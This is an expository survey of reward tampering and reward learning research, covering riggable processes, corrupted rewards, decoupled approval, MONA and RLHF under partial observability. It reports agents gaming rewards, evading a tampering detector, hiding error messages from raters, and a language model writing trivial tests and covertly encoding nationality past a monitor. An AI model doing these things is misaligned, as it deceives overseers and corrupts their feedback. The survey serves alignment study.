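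- A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by the probabilities they will end up with. This must hold from every point in the history onward.
- A process is *riggable* if some choice of policy does change that average.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the world settles the reward function, or the probability of each, independently of what the agent does, so that the agent's history only helps it work out which world it is in. In symbols, P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history).

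The running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks. The same learning rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Uninfluenceable | Either answer reveals a fact that was already settled |
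| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent says "banker" half the time, but if they disagree the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse fails, and a chess example shows why this matters. A coin decides which side the agent plays, and its reward function then favours a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that reverses the reward function without changing its side. Either way, the chance of ending up with the function that favours white is one half, so the process is unriggable. But with the switch flipped, the agent always gets rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The agent flips the switch. (Armstrong's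 stricter condition from 2015 would catch this, because once the coin has come up heads, the switch moves the probability of the white function from 1 to 0.)

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This is only limited reassurance, because the matching process may involve reward functions that nobody proposed. For the child in the table's second row, the construction gives one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function in the world where both parents say "banker", which would reward the child for doing badly as a doctor.

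Riggable processes can make an agent act in a way that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the leading question annoys the supervisor and lowers the robot's score by one point, whatever she wanted.

| Plan | If she wanted tidying | If she wanted a deep clean | Value by the robot's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the leading question, then tidy | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tidy without asking | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

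The first plan loses a point in both columns, but the robot still chooses it because the question makes the convenient column the only one that counts. The plan also beats asking the neutral question, which scores 7. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this sort of sacrifice. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would lead the best policy to make such a sacrifice. So a given riggable process may still behave tolerably with its actual rewards.

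They also trained agents on the career example in a small grid world. Entering the square with money earns 10 under the banker function, entering the square with a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1. They scored the agents by stipulating that the mother's answer is correct. They compared a standard agent, which learns from whichever parent it meets first, with an agent whose reward function is defined as what the mother would say.

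| Answers the parents will give | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
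| The same answer from both, even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks over to get an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changes only when the answer is spoken. In the second row, as in Cake or Death, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent still does less than half as well as it estimates.

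### What people would have said

The second agent in the grid world is an example of a general fix, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the goal is the function that was written there an hour ago, it is uninfluenceable. If the goal is the function that will be there an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. The fix is to make the goal the function that *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own note is no evidence of what people would have written in its absence.

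Formally, the designers fix a default policy, and the agent works out which reward functions the original learning process would have produced under it:

P(R | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history)

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For the cleaning robot, the default might be to ask the neutral question. The robot would then gain nothing by asking the leading question, because its target is the answer to the neutral one.

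Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the drawbacks of this approach. The agent can't seek out the feedback it needs and must rely on what the default policy would have come upon. A default of staying switched off might yield no feedback about situations that only a working robot creates. The agent must also reason about what would have happened, and simulating this takes extra computation. In return, the component that learns the reward function doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule, a requirement of the 2016 design.

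*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a cruder version, in which the agent predicts updates to its values using a model that leaves out any influence its own actions have on those updates. The post acknowledges that this resembles doublethink, but says it also somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information.

### What the prior and the link must get right

Each of these designs assumes a link from values to feedback, such as what she would say if she wanted a deep clean and how that would depend on the question. The incentive to corrupt appears when the agent can predict the feedback better than this link can explain it. The robot can predict that the leading question will always get "tidying", but its updating rule treats the answer as a free choice. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with a single set of Bayesian beliefs avoids this mismatch, because it uses the same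 knowledge to predict the answer and to interpret it. It therefore learns nothing from an answer it could predict with certainty.

Building such an agent is hard, because exact Bayesian reasoning is usually intractable and engineers prefer to train the reward model separately. Everitt and Hutter therefore also consider a test like the one from 2016, which permits a policy only if the reward model's expected future belief equals its present belief. This test can also be too strict. If the robot has overheard the supervisor say that she wants a deep clean, but its reward model still has even odds, then asking even the neutral question will shift the belief predictably, so the test forbids it. The test may even forbid every policy. In such cases, they suggest comparing the expected future belief with what the reward model would come to believe under a default policy, instead of with its present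 belief.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe the integrated approach as direct learning, where the agent optimises the intended reward function and uses data from people only to learn what that function is. If adapted versions of the three assumptions behind current reward function optimisation hold, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In their world of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can, and it ignores a source it knows is untrustworthy. The designers have to give the agent this knowledge of whom to trust, or a sound way to acquire it.

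An agent with a wrong link can corrupt its feedback even without an incentive to do so. Suppose the integrated robot wrongly expects honest answers to the leading question. It then values both questions at 7, so if the leading one is slightly quicker to ask, it will ask that one and deliver only 5.5. Uninfluenceability wouldn't help either, because a reward function can be wrong even if the agent can't influence it, as when someone put the wrong one in an envelope and sealed it an hour ago.

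Getting the link right beforehand also conflicts with one reason for using feedback, that people expect to correct their first attempt. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They add that a rule such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and change.

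The kind of feedback also matters. Everitt and Hutter note that if people only give a number for the current state, the hypotheses that the state is truly good and that it corrupts the number can predict the same data. Even an agent with no incentive to corrupt its feedback could then settle in a corrupted state, mistaking it for the best one available.

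## Does separating feedback from the actions it judges help?

If a robot can learn how good a place is only by going there, it cannot check whether the place distorts its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much damage this can do, and what changes if the robot can also get feedback about a place while it is somewhere else. Later designs apply a similar idea to actions. The supervisor rates an action other than the one the robot carried out, or rates a step by where she expects it to lead rather than where it led.

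### Rewards that nobody can check

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that moves between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. The agent sees only the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function C_s may change the reward in some states and leave it alone in others. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_shower turns every true reward into 1. Random noise would average out over repeated visits, but the shower gives a reading of 1 every time. The model also covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and deliberate wireheading, because it leaves open why the two rewards differ.

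"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment and acts optimally. Its no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one world, the true reward is 1 for showering and 0 for baking. The mirror world swaps these rewards and also reverses the corruption function, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step whatever it does. In at least one world it must lose 0.5 or more per step, compared with 1 for the worst possible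 agent, so no strategy can guarantee a better result than choosing at random.

Designers therefore have to assume some limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe, such as a lab where people have checked the reward channel, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, can stay in any of them, and has plenty of good states to choose from.

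Even then, an agent that treats reward purely as evidence can do as badly as one that maximises it. Suppose there are ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state that seems best from its readings. But it could get the same readings if that state were truly worth 0.1 and the state with the lowest reading were truly worth 1. Only two states would then be corrupt, as assumed, yet the agent would lose 0.9 on every later step.

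### Outvoting a corrupt state

The problem is that the robot gets evidence about the shower only when it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative called decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state s may observe a reward for another state s′. For instance, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

Suppose the robot can get a report of the shower's reward in each of three rooms, and knows that at most one room corrupts the reports received there. The report is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen and the hall. If the true reward were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the true reward is 0. With reports from only the shower and the kitchen, it couldn't tell which was wrong.

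The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get a report on each one from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority must be right. If the agent can also travel between all states, its average loss per step falls to zero in the long run.

Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare several ways of learning values:

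- Ordinary reinforcement learning fails it unless there is no corruption at all, because each state's reward is visible only from that state.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function by watching a person act, is a borderline case. What a person does in a room mostly gives evidence about places a few steps away, so there may be too few reports to outvote a corrupt one.
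- Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places.
- Careful human evaluations can reach the agent in a safe place such as the lab.

They consider the last two the most promising and suggest that combining several sources is likely to be safest. The condition fits faulty sensors well, because a sensor fault depends on where the robot is, not on what it is asking about. It fits human evaluators' mistakes much less well.

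The paper's gridworld experiments test a different remedy, the quantilizer, for cases where the agent can't cross-check its rewards. A quantilizer is a limited optimiser that picks at random among good options instead of always taking the best-looking one. In this experiment, it explored, picked a random tile from those whose observed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. The grid had 25 tiles, including several goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The other tiles gave 0.1. The results are averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

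| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (learns the value of each action and usually takes the best) | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax (favours better actions, with more randomness) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did far better on average, but their true reward varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32 to 0.39), because a run earns almost nothing if the random pick lands on the corrupt tile. Quantilization works only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The experiments don't show how well decoupled feedback works in practice, so the paper's support for it is theoretical.

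### Rating one action and executing another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions and tests it with neural networks. It builds on approval-directed agents, a design that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 and that Demski also considers. The supervisor accounts for an action's long-term consequences when she rates it, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead and has no reason to set up a chance to tamper later.

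It may still have a reason to tamper today, if the tampering action raises its own rating. One way to prevent this would be for the robot to describe each action to the supervisor and wait for her rating before doing anything. No action could then affect its own rating, but she would have to answer at every step before the robot could move. Decoupled approval gets much the same benefit without the wait:

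1. In the current state, the policy draws an action to execute. It then makes a second, independent draw for an action to be rated.
2. The robot executes the first action, and the supervisor rates the second.
3. Training makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose the supervisor would give cleaning a 1 and tampering a 0, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the robot receives next. If she always rates the action the robot has just executed, it receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With separate draws there are four cases:

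| Executed action | Rated action | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 |
| Clean | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Clean | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

If both actions are equally likely in each draw, cleaning receives an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and tampering receives (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Cleaning scores one point higher, as it would if tampering were impossible. The extra 10 points depend on which action the robot executed, so they raise both rated actions' averages equally.

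The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of the rated action k in state s, let c be the amount that tampering adds, and let ∇log π(k|s) be the direction in which training must shift the policy to make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The second term splits into two factors because the draws are independent. The second factor is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. This leaves the update that honest ratings would give. A single step can still push the policy the wrong way, but these pushes cancel out on average.

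The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the supervisor is judging. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, the robot might persuade the supervisor that tampering is a good idea. Suppose this adds 10 points when she rates tampering and nothing when she rates cleaning. Cleaning then gets an average rating of 1, while tampering averages 10 times the probability that the robot executes it. Training favours tampering if that probability is above 10 per cent and discourages it below that level. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' unproven suggestion that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough to begin with.

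The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback. The agent can push these blocks and so change the feedback it receives. In the main task, the agent should gather small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

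| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
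| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, as in the proof above. With decoupling, they tampered no more often than the agent in the last row, which gained nothing by moving the blocks. In the Q-learning agents, most of the reduction in tampering came from switching to approval without planning ahead, and decoupling then roughly halved the tampering that remained. The agents without decoupling tampered only when they happened to pass the blocks on their way to the apples.

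The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval reached its low tampering rates without any penalty for tampering.

These are averages over only two training runs per agent. More importantly, the approval came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so the simulated supervisor was very good at predicting which actions would lead to high reward. People would find this harder, especially for actions that the robot never carries out, whose results they would have to imagine.

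### Approving steps without seeing the outcome

Some tricks take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes a sofa in front of a dirty corner and then reports that it has finished. The supervisor sees a tidy room and gives it a good rating. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits part of that rating to moving the sofa, so the robot learns to do it again.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action a in state s, training maximises only

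r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approver's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary training would add all the rewards expected to follow. Under MONA, moving the sofa earns only what the supervisor thinks of it as a next step towards a clean room, which is presumably not much. She doesn't have to notice the dirt or suspect a trick.

In a causal influence diagram of MONA, no path leads from an action to any later reward, so training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or ratings. The action still affects the current approval, so the agent can gain by making the approver overrate that action.

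Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In a coding experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It got a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this pattern held across ten runs of each method.

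**Reviewing loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The data was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants, who were always meant to be rejected, than for Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality on the application made its decisions much less accurate. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it.

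**Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Agents learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. An agent that always used the trick at the start of training also unlearned it under MONA, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

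All three environments allowed a direct comparison of ordinary training and MONA, but the approver's knowledge was partly artificial. In the grid world, approval came from a computed policy that already solved the task properly. When the researchers added noise to this approval, the agent needed credit from more later steps to do the task well. The more steps it got credit from, the more likely it was to block the camera.

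How the approver forms a judgement also matters. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The summaries again came to signal nationality, because doing so led to higher-scoring decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the approver, not on how well it turned out. Asking better-informed forecasters can also bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score, which would lead the approver to reward the signal unknowingly.

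*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approver with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the camera trick. The difference between the two estimates served as approval. The first two rows below use data released by the original researchers, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned approver.

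| Training | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera. It had also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings were run only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the camera blocking. The result does show that the near-perfect figure in the second row depends on a kind of approver that nobody has outside a toy problem.

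### What the approver has to know

If the approver can't see why a step is useful, an agent trained with MONA won't learn to take it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. An approver who shared their view would have discouraged it. Training with MONA can still work better than copying an expert. If approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it can pick the best available step at each point. But it won't find long plans whose value only becomes clear at the end. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

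Choosing the size of a step involves a further trade-off. Uesato and colleagues point out that people can judge an instruction such as "go to the kitchen" more naturally than a command to a motor. But a larger step also gives the model more room to cheat within that step, which MONA does not prevent. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer, all in one step. A model can also flatter a user within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with better ways of evaluating them.

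An agent can also win approval by persuading the approver. Letting it explain each action may give her information she needs, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. Analyzing the incentives in training also can't guarantee how the trained model will behave, because the model may have picked up tendencies that this training didn't reward.

The supervisor may also be honestly mistaken. If she wrongly believes that bleach is good for a wooden floor, she will approve of bleach whether the robot has used it or only proposed it, and whether the robot asks her in the kitchen or in the lab. Collecting reports from more rooms won't correct her error, because she makes it in all of them. Everitt and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, an agent with decoupled feedback can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every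 report is wrong in the same way.

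## What must be assumed about people to infer what they want?

The supervisor who approves of bleach on a wooden floor is sincere but mistaken. A robot could work out that soap would serve her better, but only if it assumes that she approves because she has a sensible aim and a false belief. Her approval is also consistent with other explanations, including that she wants the floor ruined.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

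Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the problem under ideal conditions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The observer already knows π, what a person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. It has to infer a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her good sense as well as her biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

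Suppose she cleans a tiled floor and a wooden one. She always uses bleach, although soap would be better for the wood. At least five pairs fit:

| Split | Her reward function | Her planner | What a robot serving that reward would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 for bleach on tile or soap on wood, otherwise 0 | Picks what would be best on tile, whatever the floor | Bleach on tile, soap on wood |
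| Fully rational | 1 for bleach, 0 for soap | Picks the highest score | Bleach on both |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for bleach, 0 for soap | Picks the lowest score | Soap on both |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Uses bleach, whatever the reward function | Anything |
| Sensible split reversed | −1 for bleach on tile or soap on wood, otherwise 0 | Picks what would be worst on tile, whatever the floor | Soap on tile, bleach on wood |

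For each thing a robot could do to the two floors, at least one of these reward functions would have it do that. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore carry over the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, showing that the worst-case loss is the same whatever the robot does.

When several hypotheses fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't reveal what a person wants. Running any fitting planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But a few extra lines turn a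 program for the behaviour into the fully rational pair, in which the reward function gives a score of 1 to whatever the person would do and the planner picks the highest score. The anti-rational and indifferent pairs also need only a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible split is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the sensible split. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either. That would exclude the three degenerate splits, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

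Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible split is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to record that difference. The argument seems plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible split were the simplest, reversing it would take only two minus signs.

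People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. One might be that someone who slips on the stairs didn't want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data.

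Examining how a person reaches a decision internally might also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker, holding a strong hand against a very confident Bob. She may want money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, code that computed her decision from the cards would suggest that she wants the money, provided the variables mean what their names imply. For a human Alice, somebody would have to establish what her brain states represent.

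The choice of planner matters even more if the robot can change the person, for example by giving her the drug that makes people care only about taking it. Her behavior afterwards could mean that she is still rational and now wants only the drug, or that her wants are unchanged and the drug has disabled her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot may choose to give her the drug even if it assigns the first reading a very low probability, because a desire for the drug can be easy enough to satisfy to make up for that low probability.

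### Noisy choice

Reward learning usually relies on one particular planner, the one behind RLHF's comparison formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. A fuller version of the formula includes a number β for the rater's reliability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

G is each option's total reward. If β is 0, the rater chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the option with the higher G.

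A learner inverts the formula to infer values from choices. If a person prefers A to B in a fraction f of comparisons, the gap in value between A and B is ln(f / (1 − f)) / β. Suppose β = 1, and she prefers a spotless room to a tidy one 73 per cent of the time and a tidy room to a broken vase 95 per cent of the time. The gaps are about 1 and 2.9, so if the broken vase scores 0, the tidy room scores 2.9 and the spotless room 3.9. A hasty method that leaves the room spotless half the time and breaks the vase the other half averages about 2, so the robot should work carefully and settle for a tidy room. If the two percentages were swapped, the tidy room would score only 1 and the hasty method would still average about 2, so the robot should choose the hasty method.

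The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so only the frequency of her mistakes shows which method she would want. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, oddly, noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, which give only the order. They add that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

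Human mistakes often don't have that form. If the supervisor prefers bleach to soap for the wooden floor 95 per cent of the time because she is misinformed, the formula puts bleach 2.9 points ahead, and collecting more of her ratings only makes this wrong estimate more precise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* acknowledges that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice but treats it as an optimistic assumption, because problems that arise even with Boltzmann-rational raters are likely to be at least as bad with real ones.

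### Rewards that the evidence leaves tied

Even with the right planner and unlimited data, several reward functions may fit equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain tied under various kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |
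| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for events that can't come up, and the timing of reward within an episode |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | The timing of reward, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Everything except which actions are best in the situations the expert visits |

The timing of reward can vary through what is known as potential shaping. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

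R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which later reward counts for less. Suppose γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and Φ is 5 when the robot's bucket is full and 0 when it is empty. The robot then gains 5 for filling the bucket and loses 5 for emptying it. Over a day that starts and ends with an empty bucket the changes cancel, so the best way to spend the day stays the same.

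A tie is harmless if every tied reward function leads to equally good behaviour for the purpose at hand. Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of evidence are enough to identify the best policy in the environment where the learning took place. The exception is noiseless comparisons when outcomes depend on chance, as they do with the hasty method.

Moving to a new environment can make a harmless tie dangerous. Suppose that in one house dusting a shelf breaks a vase one time in ten, while in another house it breaks a vase half the time. Leaving the shelf alone scores 0. Three possible reward functions for dusting are:

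| Vase intact | Vase broken | Average in the first house | Average in the second house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

A robot that learns by watching the supervisor dust in the first house can't tell these apart, because her choices depend only on the average. In the second house, they lead to opposite actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that such ties can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. A simple remedy in this case is to have her compare a clip of an intact vase with one of a broken vase, which removes the tie. Skalse and colleagues recommend combining data sources whose ties differ, but they find that most sources leave similar ties within a single environment, so evidence from several environments may help more.

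If no further evidence is available, the robot still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick one of the tied reward functions arbitrarily and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option x that minimises

max over r in F of L(r, x)

where F is the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, and L(r, x) is what x would lose if r were the true one.

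Suppose the feedback doesn't show whether the supervisor values a deep clean at 4 and tidying at 1, or a deep clean at 0 and tidying at 10. A deep clean could turn out 10 worse than the better choice, and tidying only 3 worse, so a robot that has to pick one should tidy. The 3 also measures how uninformative the feedback is for this decision. With the vases in the second house, the robot could lose 4 whether it dusts the shelf or leaves it alone, so it has a reason to ask for more feedback first.

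Lazzati and Metelli have developed an efficient algorithm for only one kind of task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. Their guarantee also requires that F contain the true reward function, which it may not if we assume the wrong planner. If we assume nothing about the planner, F contains every reward function and its negative, so a cautious method has no basis for choosing.

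### Means taken for ends

The comparison model assumes that a rater counts only the reward earned within a clip. She may instead judge how promising the situation looks when the clip ends. She is then reporting what reinforcement learning calls value, meaning expected future reward, but the learning algorithm treats it as reward. For example, a rater will probably prefer two seconds of a robot filling a bucket to two seconds of it standing still, even if she doesn't want a full bucket for its own sake.

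Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 to a rater, cleaning takes an hour, and the reward model turns her approval of filling a bucket into a reward of 2. If the robot can empty and refill the bucket in a minute, it earns about 120 an hour by doing so repeatedly, but only 12 by filling the bucket once and cleaning the floor. The reward for filling the bucket would be harmless if emptying it carried a penalty of 2, because the two together would be potential shaping. The rater would supply that penalty if she judged every clip by how much it changed the prospects of a clean floor, but not if she welcomed progress and overlooked setbacks, even though her ratings would still be sincere.

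MONA uses such forecasts on purpose, but it escapes the bucket loop because training never adds up the approval of successive steps.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. When the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. She compares logs by what she expects to have happened, so her choices follow

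P(log o preferred to log o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

where E[G | o] is the total reward she expects given her beliefs on seeing log o.

Suppose skipping the program is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values the log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding the error therefore lowers the true value of the outcome from −5 to −6 but raises its apparent value from −5 to −0.6. Hiding a failure would look worse to her than admitting it only if she thought the probability that a silent log concealed a failure was above five sixths.

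Standard RLHF takes these ratings as verdicts on what happened, so it trains for whatever looks best to the rater. The paper proves that a policy which looks best but isn't will show at least one of two faults when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.)

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the rater overestimates the policy by more on average, and its apparent score is higher.
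- *Overjustification* means that she underestimates the policy by less, but its true reward is lower. An assistant might print long logs that she would rather not read, because a silent success could look to her like a skipped step.

A learner could do better if it knew what she believed when she saw each log. Even then, some ambiguity might remain, because her ratings would not change if the reward function changed in a way that left the reward she expects from each log the same. When the installation succeeds, the log looks identical whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The learner can therefore infer only an average over the two cases from her ratings, and a reward function that gives a very high reward for success with the messages switched off can fit those ratings perfectly.

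The researchers compared the two approaches in four small simulated cases. Standard learning never found the best policy, while learning with the correct belief model found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings left the reward function ambiguous.

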